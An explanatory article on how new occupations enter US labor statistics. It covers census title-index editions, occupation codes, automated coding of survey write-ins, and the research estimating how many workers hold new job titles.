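# How Early New Occupations Can Be Detected in Labor Statistics

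## What counts as a new occupation, and what "early" means

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau ask households and employers what work people do, sort the answers into a standard list of occupations, and publish how many people work in each one and what they earn. Schools, job centers and legislators use these figures to plan. The agencies rarely change the list, because stable categories let them compare one decade with the next, but employers and workers create new kinds of work all the time. A new occupation can therefore employ people for years before any official table lists it separately. The length of this delay depends on what counts as new and which data one checks.

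### One worker, several descriptions

A technician who maintains equipment in a North Carolina drug factory needs mechanical and electrical repair skills and some understanding of how the plant makes its medicines. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up*, an analysis of work that official figures miss, discusses this role at length.

A *task* is a unit of work activity that produces something, such as finding out why a robotic liquid handler has stopped or getting an automated bioreactor (a vessel for growing cells) back into service. *Skills* are what a worker knows and can do, and applies to tasks. A *job title* is the name that a worker and her employer give to a bundle of tasks and skills, such as "biomechatronics technician". Another employer may give the same bundle a different title.

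BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* distinguishes an *occupation* from a job. A job is the set of activities that one person performs, and it varies a little from one workplace to the next. An occupation groups many jobs whose holders all perform certain defining tasks. For example, "coronary care unit staff nurse" is a job title within the occupation of registered nurse.

An *occupation code* is the number that statisticians assign to an occupation. Federal agencies must use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which lists 867 detailed occupations and gives each a six-digit code. In the code for animal scientists, 19-1011, the 19 stands for life, physical and social science, the next digit for life scientists, the next two for agricultural and food scientists, and the last for animal scientists. Biomechatronics technicians have no code of their own, so a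 government coder has to choose among related occupations such as industrial machinery mechanics, mechanical engineers and bioengineers.

To make that choice, coders go by the work and disregard the job title. If a job fits two occupations, they pick the one that requires more skill, or, if both require about the same, the one that takes more of the worker's time. Work that fits no listed occupation goes into a *residual category*, an "all other" code at the end of its group. Either way, coders who follow the rules correctly record the technician as something else. She counts as employed, but no table shows what is new about her work.

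Economists call what such a worker does *new work*. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as new job tasks or job categories that require specialized human expertise. A slightly looser but more practical definition is job tasks or specialties for people that did not exist before or were too rare for anyone to record. The rarity clause is important because some specialties exist before they are recorded. Sommeliers poured wine long before 2010, and counselors treated mental illness before 1970, but the Census Bureau did not find these specialties common enough to list by name until its editions for those years. The words "for people" exclude tasks that machines perform from the start, because those tasks give nobody a job.

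The way researchers measure new occupations does not quite match the definition. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) count the titles that appear for the first time in an edition of the census title index, the Census Bureau's list of tens of thousands of job titles. That edition is the title's *vintage*. "Artificial intelligence specialist" has the vintage 2000 because it was first listed in that edition, although people had done the work in earlier decades.

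### New names, new tasks, new occupations

A new title alone is weak evidence of a new occupation, because employers sometimes just rename old work. Autor and colleagues did not count "software applications developer" as new when it appeared in the census title index, because "software developer" was already there. Crosby (2002), in *New and emerging occupations*, an article for BLS's career magazine, recalls a prediction that "wireless technician" would become a distinct occupation. The people who put up wireless towers turned out to do much the same work as those who put up towers for satellite and cable television.

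Old occupations can also come back into demand and be reported as new or emerging. When BLS asked employers about new and emerging occupations in 2001, their answers included drivers of horse-drawn carriages, whom entertainment districts had begun to hire, and neon glass benders, who were needed again because demand for neon signs had returned. Pikulinski (2004), in *New and emerging occupations*, noted that carriage driving was clearly not new but kept it on the list as noteworthy. Such a list is a reasonable guide to hiring, but it doesn't reliably identify new occupations.

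New tasks within an existing occupation are a different case, because the work changes but the name doesn't. Base Power, a Texas company that installs home batteries, advertises for a "journeyman electrician" who has an electrician's ordinary training and license but must also handle systems that send power both ways between the house and the grid. Brookings calls roles like this "retooled jobs". Similarly, BLS has observed that administrative assistants are now more likely to support executives or take on budgeting than to file and type. These changes don't appear in sources that record only titles. One of the few official records of them is *Emerging Tasks*, a file that accompanies O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations. Each row pairs an occupation with a new or revised task and gives the number of workers who wrote it in.

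A new occupation has its own training and its own career path. According to Crosby, one usually starts to form when employers need somebody to do a task that nobody has done before, and workers in existing occupations add it to their jobs. Some of them specialize, and the specialty becomes an occupation if the task is different enough and becomes the main job of enough people. Bioinformatics, for example, developed after scientists began decoding the human genome in 1990, when laboratories asked computer experts, or biologists who knew some computing, to organize the data. By 2002 "bioinformatics specialist" was a common title, schools taught the subject, and most practitioners held advanced degrees in chemistry, biology or a health profession, which set them apart from other database programmers. The North Carolina technician's job is partway through the same process. Employers there ask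 for her combination of skills, and a local community college is launching a program to teach it.

Nobody has a clear test for when a specialty has become an occupation. Crosby's hardest case is the geographic information systems specialist, a common title in job advertisements around 2000. Some of these people programmed databases, some drew maps, and some planned cities, so the title might have covered three existing occupations or one new one. "Data engineer" raises the same question today because O*NET maps it to three separate occupations. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (2026) suggests looking for a shared vocabulary of skills together with a body of workers who share an identity. That seems a better guide than the job title alone, though someone still has to decide how much sharing is enough.

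Many official studies define a new occupation as one missing from the current classification. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Emerging and Evolving Occupations* does this, with wind technician as its example. The rule is easy to apply, but it makes novelty depend on how old the classification is. Minnesota's 1998 survey of new occupations compared employers' answers with the 1980 SOC, so a job that had existed for 17 years could count as new. In *Occupations Observatory*, Beblavý, Akgüc and colleagues (2016) explicitly include existing occupations that have only recently gained recognition or importance. That is defensible as long as the date of recognition is not taken as the date the occupation began.

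### The stages a role passes through, and two kinds of lag

A role that ends up in official statistics typically goes through six stages.

1. *First practitioners.* A few people do the work, usually under an older title.
2. *A shared title.* Employers and workers in different places settle on one name and use it in advertisements and résumés.
3. *Write-ins.* Workers give that name, in their own words, when a survey asks their occupation.
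4. *An entry in a title list.* Census staff notice the write-ins and add the title to the census title index, where it still sits under a broader code.
5. *An official code.* The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which has the final word on the SOC, approves a separate detailed occupation.
6. *A published employment count.* BLS or the Census Bureau reports how many people hold the occupation.

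Orville and Wilbur Wright worked in a new occupation during its early stages. In the 1900 census each gave his occupation as "Merchant, bicycle", and in 1910 as "Inventor, aeroplane". "Airplane designer" entered the title index in its 1950 edition. Massage therapists founded a professional association in the 1940s and got their own SOC title in 2000.

Roles do not always go through the stages in order, and many never complete them. O*NET can describe a new specialty before it has its own SOC code by adding digits after a decimal point to an existing code, but no count of workers comes with the description. As National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) explains, O*NET at that time described accountants and auditors separately, while BLS published wages and employment only for the two together. Researchers listed horticulture therapy aide as emerging in 1976, and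 more than 25 years later it was still small enough for popular books to list it as emerging again. Several AI roles now have a shared title but no code. *Noise is Signal* (2026) counts more than 12,000 job postings in 2024 for four of them, including prompt engineer and AI safety researcher.

The *recording lag* of a data source is the time from a role's first appearance to its first entry in that source. It depends on both the role and the source, so one occupation can have a recording lag of months in job advertisements and of decades in the SOC. For aircraft designers, the lag in the census title index was about 40 years measured from the Wrights' 1910 answer, and seven years longer measured from their first flight in 1903. People rarely record when a kind of work begins, so two recording lags are comparable only if both are measured from the same sort of event.

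The *publication lag* is the time from data collection to the release of a usable figure. Suppose the next SOC revision gives biomechatronics technicians a code. According to BLS's *2028 SOC Revision*, agencies will start using the new codes in 2028, which ends the recording lag. If the occupation is so small that a reliable count takes five years of interviews from the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large household survey, those interviews will run from 2028 through 2032, and the figure cannot come out before 2033.

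A source is usefully early if it yields a figure or a warning while the role is still uncommon and there is time to act, for example by opening a course. A short recording lag alone does not guarantee this. The source's *precision*, the share of flagged candidates that turn out to be real new occupations, must also be high enough. Precision tends to fall as one looks earlier, because most new occupations never grow large. Brookings reports that some colleges set up programs for electric-vehicle fleet technicians and then had to close or redirect them when the local jobs did not appear.

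### Why the timing matters

In a survey of the economics of tasks, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) distinguish technologies that make people more productive at their existing tasks, technologies that improve machines, technologies that automate tasks by shifting them from people to machines, and technologies that create new tasks. Each type affects the demand for workers and labor's share of national income differently. Automation by itself causes *task displacement*. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical telephone switching city by city, and the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade of each changeover. *Task creation*, the appearance of new tasks that employ people, has the opposite effect, and economists also call it reinstatement. Whether workers as a group gain or lose depends on both, so the formal accounting weighs one against the other.

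Official statistics track declining occupations much better than new ones. A declining occupation usually has its own code and a long data series, so its losses are visible. People who take up new tasks are counted under old codes or in residual categories, sometimes for decades. They are included in total employment, but the tables don't show whether their work is new. A policymaker who sees only the losses could conclude that AI is simply removing work, and neglect training for roles that are already hiring. Someone who watches only new titles in job advertisements could just as easily overestimate job creation, because many of those titles are new names for old work or will be gone in a few years.

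### Who reports what

The sources differ first in who does the reporting. Household surveys such as the ACS and the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) collect a job title and a brief description of duties, and the coder usually cannot ask for more detail. Employer surveys can get finer detail because they allow follow-up calls, but BLS notes that they leave out the self-employed, unpaid family workers and people who work in private households. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2021) describes a continuous collection. It reaches most workers through their employers but uses experts for small or new occupations. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires these experts to have at least five years' experience as a practitioner, trainer or supervisor, a requirement that is hard to meet for an occupation less than five years old. Job advertisements and online profiles carry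 the titles that employers and workers use, without official coding, and many job boards also sort vacancies by their own lists of titles.

| Source | Who reports | Unit recorded | How often it is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household surveys (CPS, ACS) | Workers or members of their household | Write-in, then an occupation code | Monthly (CPS), yearly (ACS) |
| Census title index | Census coders, from write-ins | Job title | About once a decade; recent editions 2000, 2010, 2018 |
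| BLS employer survey | Employers | Jobs and wages per SOC code | Yearly |
| SOC | Agencies and the public propose, OMB decides | Occupation code | 1980, 2000, 2010, 2018; next 2028 |
| O*NET | Sampled workers and occupation experts | Tasks and skills of an occupation | Continually, some occupations at a time |
| Job advertisements | Employers | Title, duties, required skills | Daily |
| Job boards' title lists | Board operators | Title | At each board's discretion |
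| Résumés and online profiles | Workers | Titles, dates, skills | Whenever workers edit them |

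## How a new job title enters the census index

Of the sources in the table, the census title index is the closest to a dated register of new work in the United States. Many of its entries began as workers' own words, and coders have used it in much the same way since 1900. But the Census Bureau compiles it as a lookup list to show coders which code to give each answer, not to track new work, and many of its gaps result from that.

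### From a write-in to a listed title

A new job title first appears as a worker's answer on a form. The 2025 ACS questionnaire asks workers for their employer and kind of business, then asks two open questions, one about their main occupation and one about its most important activities or duties. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*, a set of Census Bureau slides by Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026), gives "data scientist" and "building machine-learning models" as model answers. Many respondents give less useful answers. Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process*, found about 56 kinds of useless reply in the answers from 2019 to 2022, and "don't know" was the most common.

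Clerical coders at the U.S. Census Bureau's National Processing Center in Jeffersonville, Indiana, match a respondent's answer to a title in the index and copy the code beside it. The Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Indexes* list over 31,000 occupation titles and another 21,000 for industries, while Autor and colleagues give a figure of roughly 35,000 occupation titles per edition. These occupation titles map to 570 codes. Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009) reports that in the 2000 edition the median code covered 33 titles and more than 500 titles contained the word "engineer".

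Sometimes no title in the index fits, but the coder can still choose a code from the duties. If coders keep seeing the same unlisted title, they bring it to managers, who review whether it is distinct enough from the existing titles and common enough to deserve an entry. A title that passes goes into the index under an existing code. For example, "artificial intelligence specialist" was added under "computer scientists and systems analysts", and only that broader name appears in the published tables.

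Neither test has a numerical threshold. *These are the 46 newest jobs identified by the US government*, a 2019 Quartz article, reports that there are no exact rules, only that more respondents must be naming the job and that it must differ sufficiently from the others. Its example is the doula, who is paid to support women through pregnancy and childbirth. Doulas had worked for decades, but the title entered the list only in 2016, after their numbers rose in the early 2010s. Quartz says OMB makes the final decision, but this probably confuses the index with the SOC, because Autor and colleagues describe the review of titles as internal to the Census Bureau. If they are right, a title needs no other agency's approval, which is one reason the index can pick up a role well before the SOC does.

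Write-ins are the main source of new entries, but Lin notes that revisers of the census system have also drawn on field research and on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), the Department of Labor's old catalog of job definitions.

Rare titles are hard to notice. The ACS yields a little over 2 million cases a year to code, and about 160 million Americans have jobs, so the survey covers roughly one worker in 80. A title that 10,000 people hold would appear about 125 times a year, and one that 1,000 people hold about a dozen times. Those cases would be spread over many coders and probably several spellings, so someone has to remember having seen the title before to notice that it is recurring.

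### What automated coding changes

Until 2012, coders handled every ACS case by hand. The Bureau then introduced an autocoder, a program that assigns codes automatically. It compared each answer with a dictionary of words and phrases from answers that coders had already handled, and used logistic regression to estimate the probability that each candidate code was correct. The program accepted the best code if its probability was at least 88 percent. If either the industry or the occupation code fell below that threshold, a coder reviewed both. About 70 percent of cases still went to coders.

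In late 2025 the Bureau put a new autocoder into the ACS. It uses Llama, Meta's open language model, which the developers trained further on write-ins that coders had handled in 2024 and some from 2023. It predicts industry and occupation together, so an employer such as "hospital" helps it code a vague job title, and it can choose only from the fixed code lists. Beckhusen and colleagues report that the share of cases coded fully by machine rose from 28 to 52 percent. Coders now receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year. At the cutoff the developers chose, the error rate is about 6 percent, the most the Bureau allows its human coders.

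This is a clear gain for ordinary coding but may make new titles harder to notice. Beckhusen and colleagues list as drawbacks of this type of model that it can struggle with new or emerging terms and takes a long time to update. Better accuracy would not fix a second problem. The cutoff measures how sure the program is about the *code*, and a title can be entirely new and still easy to code. If coders in 2024 filed most people who wrote "prompt engineer" under software developers, the model would then do the same with high confidence, and no coder would see the next prompt engineer.

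The old program was bad at handling unfamiliar titles and tended to leave them to people, which made new occupations easier to detect. Beckhusen and colleagues report overall error and coding rates for the new program but no separate figure for unfamiliar titles, so nobody outside the Bureau can tell how much detection has suffered.

The Bureau did test a design more closely tied to the index. Zakrzeski and colleagues had a language model turn each answer and each listed title into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then searched for the titles closest to the answer. On 10,449 write-ins from 2019, this method found the best code for both industry and occupation in 51 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for the program then in use. Staff can add a new title to such a system without retraining it, and could flag for review any answer that lies far from every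 listed title. But the search sometimes returns a plausible wrong match, and it needs another step to choose the final code. The contractors who compared this design with the trained classifier chose the classifier.

### Finding the new titles by comparing editions

The published index does not mark its new entries. Between editions, the Bureau also renames outdated titles, adds new wordings of existing ones and removes gendered forms such as "key boy". A list of the titles that appear only in the later edition will therefore include many for work that is not new.

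Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, devised the method that later researchers have built on. He wanted to know which cities adapt fastest to new technology, and saw that revisions to lists of job titles happened to provide a record of it. He compared titles rather than codes because codes also change for administrative reasons. For instance, after employment grew in the 1960s, the census gave lawyers and judges separate codes, though neither profession was new.

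Lin used the DOT for two of his three comparisons, from 1965 to 1977 and from 1977 to 1991. The DOT is especially useful here because the Department of Labor published conversion tables showing which titles were new and which it had only renamed or renumbered. The 1991 table let him remove 310 titles that looked new. He also dropped alternate names for the same job and umbrella titles that cover many jobs, which cut the 1977 list from 2,292 new titles to 1,152. For his third comparison, between the 1990 and 2000 editions of the census index, he matched titles by computer, allowing for typographic differences, and then checked the rest by hand. The remaining new titles include "web designer", "AIDS counselor" and "dosimetrist", a person who works out the proper doses in radiation therapy.

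Lin counted 1,152 new titles among 12,695 in 1977, 830 among 12,741 in 1991, and 840 among 30,900 in 2000, or about 9, 7 and 3 percent of each list. The falling share is not evidence of a slowdown, because the 2000 figure comes from the census index, which is more than twice as long as the DOT used for the earlier years and is compiled by a different agency. He attributes part of the variation to the sources and allows for it in his estimates.

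Lin tested how much his results depend on the cleaning by compiling second lists under different rules. For 2000 he used internal census records and counted a title only if the Bureau had flagged it as new, it had no 1990 code, it was not an alternate name, and no comment attributed it to a split, an adjustment or an earlier coding error. This gave 814 titles, close to the 840 from the first method, although the two lists may not contain the same titles. For 1991 he kept only the titles from the last review before publication, which were the most likely to reflect work that appeared in the 1980s, and the list shrank from 830 to 89. With the alternative lists, cities that started with more college graduates still had more new work, but the estimated effect was more than 40 percent smaller. Such findings seem reliable in direction but much less so in size.

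In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues extended the method to the census index alone, covering editions from 1930 to 2018. They had the historical volumes typed in by hand and compared successive editions using fuzzy matching, which pairs titles that are nearly but not exactly alike. An extensive manual review then removed titles that were only rewordings. A title counted as new only if it added a particular task specialization, a work method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement.

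This rule excluded "software applications developer" because the extra word did not reflect any discernible change in the work. "Solar photovoltaic electrician" also adds words to an old title, but it passed because solar installations demand electrical skills that ordinary wiring does not. "Pediatric orthodontist" passed because it reflects a new clientele for dentists. Quartz, working separately, rejected "director of application development" because "application developer" already existed. These judgments are sensible, but another careful reader might make some of them differently.

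For each edition, Autor and colleagues pick out one title that seems to reflect tastes, incomes or demographics and one that plausibly came from technology:

| Edition | Tastes, incomes or demographics | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Acrobatic dancer | Operator of automatic welding machines |
| 1950 | Tattooer | Airplane designer |
| 1960 | Pageants director | Textile chemist |
| 1970 | Mental-health counselor | Computer applications engineer |
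| 1980 | Hypnotherapist | Controller of remotely piloted vehicles |
| 1990 | Conference planner | Circuit layout designer |
| 2000 | Amusement park worker | Artificial intelligence specialist |
| 2010 | Sommelier | Wind turbine technician |
| 2018 | Drama therapist | Cybersecurity analyst |

The titles added in each edition are those that census staff recognized since the previous one. Entry dates need some caution for titles that reflect tastes, incomes or demographics. Tattooing existed before the 1940s, and people worked in amusement parks long before 2000. Manual review can remove a title that duplicates an earlier entry, but it cannot catch old work that the index had never listed. The dates are more informative for technological titles, and across the whole list they roughly match the decades in which the titles became common in books.

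### Gaps in the series

The Bureau does not systematically delete obsolete titles, since someone may report one again. Autor and colleagues therefore conclude that the index cannot measure the disappearance of work. The employment tables have the opposite bias, showing decline well and creation badly. Because the index keeps obsolete titles, its growth from about 25,000 titles in 1950 to 31,000 in 2000 does not indicate how many kinds of work people were doing. These titles also enlarge the denominator when researchers calculate what share of an occupation's titles is new, which lowers the share.

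Timing is the more serious weakness. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues report that the Census Bureau added very few titles in the 1990 and 2010 editions. They believe the reason was administrative priorities rather than a real lull in new work. Someone looking at the raw counts by decade could easily mistake the Bureau's slow updating for a slowdown in new work. To deal with this, they merge the 1990 additions with those of 2000, and the 2010 additions with those of 2018. A title in the merged 2018 group may therefore have spread at any time in the preceding 18 years.

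Lin's example of computer support specialists suggests how long the census can take to list a new occupation. Desktop computers and commercial database software became widespread in the mid-1980s, and people soon had jobs helping others to use them. The census first cataloged that work in 2000, about 15 years later. Lin blames the ten-year census cycle, but that may not explain the whole delay, since the 1990 edition could have included at least the first of these jobs.

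Quartz's count for the 2010s fits the same pattern. Its reporters compared the 2010 list with one from 2016 and found 46 new jobs, including genetic counselor, fiber optic cable installer and professional poker player. They did part of the work by hand and admit that they may have missed some. Even so, 46 in six years is far fewer than the 840 that Lin found for the 1990s, and new work is unlikely to have become that much rarer.

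The public record stops after 2018. Autor and colleagues, writing in March 2026, used survey answers up to 2023, but the latest index they could match them to was for the 2018 ACS, so their data miss every title that arose in between. No newer edition appears to have come out since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Code Lists & Crosswalks* offers a 2022 list for industries, but its latest occupation list is from 2018. The monthly CPS likewise uses 2022 industry codes and 2018 occupation codes, according to the Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Classification*.

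The Bureau describes the index as "continuously updated" from census and survey responses, so its staff may have a working list that includes newer titles. Outsiders, however, can date a title only by the edition in which it appears. Because the census occupation codes derive from the SOC, whose next revision takes effect in 2028, the Bureau seems unlikely to publish a full new edition before then. If so, a job title that became common in 2019 would not appear publicly for at least nine years, and the titles that came with generative AI would not appear until at least 2028.

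### Measuring novelty by meaning

Manual review is slow, and two teams may disagree about the same title. Kim, Merritt and Peri (2024), in *Measuring and Predicting "New Work" in the United States*, replace much of the judgment with a calculation. According to their summary of the research, *The Geography and Determinants of 'New Work' in the United States* (2024), an algorithm called Continuous Bag of Words processes millions of documents and gives each word a vector based on the words around it, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Job titles get vectors in the same way. A title in the later list counts as new if its similarity to every title in the earlier list is below a cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff according to the quality of the source documents and apply the test within each of 350 occupation codes for the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s.

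Measuring distance in meaning should filter out mere rewording. "Software applications developer" should be so close to "software developer" that nobody has to decide whether it is new. But the method will probably make different mistakes. It may miss a real specialty within an old trade, such as solar electrician, because the new title is too close to its parent. It may also count a fashionable word for familiar work as new, because distance from earlier titles doesn't show when people began doing the work. "Barista" is a possible example. Kim and colleagues list it with "sommelier" among jobs that did not exist in the United States before 2000, which is wrong at least for sommeliers, whose job existed but had not been listed in the index.

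With these methods, Kim and colleagues reach nearly the same answer as Lin on the main question. They find that the local share of college graduates in 1980 predicts new work better than any other variable they tried. Unlike Lin, they also argue that the link is causal, using the historical location of colleges, some founded long before the period, to isolate differences in the supply of graduates.

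The studies disagree on the other predictors. Lin finds that a varied mix of local industries matters a good deal, and that population density adds no detectable predictive power once he accounts for education and industry mix. Kim and colleagues rank density and a low share of manufacturing directly after education. They also find that exposure to computers and robots predicts little new work on average, whereas Autor and colleagues find that new titles are strongly concentrated in occupations where new inventions improve what workers produce. These last two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Autor and colleagues separate such inventions from those that replace workers, and the second kind does not predict new titles in their data either.

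The two studies disagree more sharply about trade. Autor and colleagues find that competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it affected. Kim and colleagues find no significant effect of trade on average, but a positive effect in dense, well-educated places. The algorithm may not explain all of this difference, because Autor and colleagues follow occupations, while Kim and colleagues compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market. A trade shock could easily shrink one occupation while pushing a prosperous city toward others.

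Neither approach can find a title missing from its source list, so a better measure of novelty cannot fill in the years after 2018. Kim and colleagues point out, however, that their algorithm will work on any complete list of jobs, in any country or period. Their 2026 revision, *The Role of College Education in the Rise of "New Work"*, examines online vacancies from 2017 to 2022, which do not depend on the census calendar, and the link with college education appears there too.

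## How many people work in new job titles

The census title index records when a title was added, such as "cybersecurity analyst" in the 2018 edition, but not how many people hold it. The Census Bureau's public files give each worker's occupation code but not the words the worker wrote, so outside researchers have had to estimate how many people hold new titles. In 2026 Autor and colleagues published the first count for this century that uses workers' own answers, and it is much lower than the estimates.

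### Estimating from the share of new titles

The standard method comes from Lin, who multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by the share of its titles that are new:

employment in new work = employment in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

Suppose the index lists 200 titles under an occupation and 10 of them are new. The formula then puts 5 percent of the occupation's workers in new work, or 5,000 people if the occupation employs 100,000. Adding up the results for all occupations gives a national figure. Economists call this an imputation, meaning they fill in a number nobody has observed.

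The formula is right only if new titles have as many workers, on average, as old ones. In the example, every title gets 500 people. But a title usually enters the index when it has just become common enough to notice. If the 10 new titles have 50 workers each, they have 500 workers in total, and the estimate of 5,000 is ten times too high. The titles may later grow until the estimate is about right, or they may die out. The formula is least reliable just after a title appears, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

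Lin knew about this problem but was mainly interested in comparing cities. If new titles have fewer workers than old ones everywhere, the totals are too high but the ranking of cities still holds. His comparison would be less reliable if most of the workers were in a few new titles. He thought the uneven spread of new titles made the problem less serious. Most occupations had no new titles, and in a few nearly all titles were new. In 2000, for example, 29 of the 30 titles under "network systems and data communication analysts" were new.

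He also checked the formula against a special version of the April 1971 CPS, in which coders had given most workers a detailed title from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Across occupations, the share of titles that were new explained 64 percent of the variation in the share of workers who held new titles, or 87 percent when he counted only titles that appeared in the survey. Most new titles had almost no workers, but new titles had more workers on average than old ones, which suggests that a few were large and that the formula underestimates the share of workers in new titles. But only 3,885 of the 12,695 titles appeared in the survey, and Lin warns against generalizing from it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues ran a similar check on the 1940 census and found the opposite. Occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, but the number rose less than one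 for one.

The results also depend heavily on how the index changes. Lin estimated that 8.5 percent of workers in 1980 did work that was missing from the previous list, 8.2 percent in 1990 and 4.4 percent in 2000. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use the *New Frontiers* data and report 3.8 percent in 1990 and 11.4 percent in 2000. From 1990 to 2000, the share therefore fell by almost half in Lin's series and tripled in the other. Both series use the 2000 census index, so most of the gap for that year probably comes from which titles each counted as new. The 3.8 percent figure for 1990 reflects the Bureau's sparse updating that decade, and the highest figure in the second series, 26.7 percent in 1950, is partly due to a reorganization of the index.

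### The 60 percent estimate

The best-known estimate is that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the Bureau had added since 1940. Autor and colleagues calculated it in *New Frontiers* by applying the formula to the whole period at once. For each of 12 broad occupational groups, they divided the total number of titles added since 1940 by the number of titles in the 2018 index, then multiplied the result by the group's 2018 employment. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. They describe the figures as approximate.

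Others tend to drop that caution when they repeat the number. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America economists argue that 60 percent of the jobs in the United States today did not exist in 1940. The estimate doesn't show that, because some of the new titles, like "sommelier", name work that people did before the title entered the index. Autor and colleagues write that new titles often mark a niche that has grown, or new expertise within an old activity, and only rarely a kind of work nobody had done before.

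Obsolete titles add to the uncertainty because they stay in the index, and the formula assigns 2018 workers to them. The use of a new title in books typically drops by 20 to 50 percent in the three to five decades after it enters the index. Titles from before 1940 have also faded, so it is hard to say whether this makes the 60 percent estimate too high or too low.

### Counting from workers' own answers

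For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used the confidential ACS files, which contain the write-ins, for 2011 and for 2014 through 2023. They left out 2012 because it lacked the weights that make the sample representative, and 2013 because it lacked the write-ins. Their sample included about 18.4 million workers aged 16 to 64.

They first corrected the text's spelling, removed punctuation and wrote out abbreviations such as "C.E.O." A program then compared each answer with the index titles under the same occupation code. It scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how many three-character sequences they shared, so "wind turbine tech" would score well against "technician, wind turbine". Each worker got the highest-scoring title. If that title was new, the worker counted as doing new work only if the score was at least 0.5. The researchers set no such minimum for old titles, because they expected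 most people to do existing work and wanted to avoid false matches. They report that other cutoffs give similar findings.

Individual answers to the 1940 and 1950 censuses are now public, so they could be analyzed with a language model that compares meanings instead of letters, using a minimum score of 0.7. The cutoffs for comparing meanings and comparing letters apply to different kinds of score, so the higher one is not necessarily stricter.

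They also reclassified some catch-all titles as old, such as "aircraft worker, not specified," which entered the index in 1990. Nobody writes "not specified" on a form, and without those words the title would match the answers of many people in long-established jobs.

The result is that 18.3 percent of workers held titles that had entered the index since 1970. The formula gives 32.8 percent for the same period, or about one worker in three. The gap varies a great deal among the 12 groups:

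| Occupation group | Imputed share in new titles (%) | Directly counted share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 45 | 7 |
| Transportation | 25 | 7 |
| Farming and mining | 24 | 7 |
| Professionals | 33 | 18 |
| Managers | 30 | 21 |
| Technicians | 39 | 39 |
| Health services | 43 | 54 |
| All 12 groups | 33 | 18 |

The formula overestimates employment in new titles most in sales, where the index has many new titles but most workers probably still use a few old ones. Health services is the only group for which its estimate is too low.

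Autor and colleagues summarize the agreement between the methods with two correlations. The first, 0.91, compares how new-title workers are divided among occupations, such as what share are professionals or technicians. The second, 0.51, compares the share of each occupation's own workers who hold new titles. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a large group such as professionals will contain many new-title workers under either method. The lower one better tests whether counting titles reveals where new work is concentrated, and it is mediocre. Much of the disagreement is in sales, and leaving that group out would raise the lower correlation to about 0.77, based on the published figures for the 12 groups.

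The formula seems to overstate the share of workers in new titles most when the titles are young. Among workers whom Autor and colleagues could trace from the 1940 census to the 1950 census, 2.2 percent held a title in 1940 that had entered the index in the 1930s. Esposito and Zhang report an imputed figure of 9.7 percent for the same year and decade, more than four times as high. In the recent surveys, where the titles are up to about 50 years old, the formula gives less than twice the direct count. The older comparison is rough because men are easier to trace than women and the matching rules are strict, but it is consistent with the idea that new titles start with few workers.

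The 18.3 percent covers titles added since 1970 and the 60 percent covers titles added since 1940, so the two aren't directly comparable. Nobody has a direct count since 1940 for today's workers, because the Bureau changed its occupation codes so much between 1970 and 1980 that recent answers can't be matched to earlier new titles. If the formula overstated the share for the longer period in the same proportion, the 60 percent would shrink to about a third. The correction is probably smaller, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had decades to gain workers.

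Most errors in the direct count make it too low. It misses titles that arose after 2018. It also depends on what people call themselves, so an electrician who installs solar panels but writes "electrician" is counted as doing old work. And because the program searches only under the code a worker already has, a wrong code can hide a new title.

Autor and colleagues suggest analyzing how the write-ins change over time, without waiting for the Bureau to update the index. They expect this to reveal new specialties earlier and more often. It would also avoid the formula's main weakness, because analysts could track a title's growth from its first few holders.

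### Who holds new titles

People with more education are more likely to hold new titles. Among workers in the same occupation, industry and county, those with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do so than high school graduates, a sizable gap when the average is 18.3 percent. Urban workers are slightly more likely than rural workers to hold new titles, and women slightly more likely than men. Self-employed workers are about 3 percentage points less likely, perhaps because many describe themselves simply as owners.

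Within a given occupation, workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new titles, but only by 0.4 percentage points over those aged 30 to 54 and 0.8 points over those aged 55 to 64. When all occupations are pooled, workers aged 30 to 54 are the most likely to hold them. Tracking only young workers would therefore miss many people in new roles.

The jobs that carry new titles have changed more than the people who hold them. In 1950, more than four in ten workers with new titles had production or clerical jobs, while in the recent surveys more than four in ten are professionals or managers. For workers without a four-year degree, new titles have shifted from factory and office jobs toward health and personal services, which usually pay less.

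Autor and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort about 28,000 new titles by whether technology was the likely cause, and it labeled 55 percent as technology-linked. They checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 95. But only about a third of the people who hold new titles in the recent surveys have a technology-linked one. In health services, more than half of all workers hold new titles, and hardly any of those titles are technology-linked.

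Of the traced workers who held a new title in 1940, 19 percent also held one in 1950, compared with 7 percent of the others. Some had kept the same job, but the group as a whole was also 1.3 percentage points more likely than similar workers to hold a title that first appeared in the 1940s. People who have taken up one new specialty seem somewhat more inclined to take up another, so a survey that followed them over time might find new roles sooner than one that sampled everybody equally.

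### Whether higher pay could be an early signal

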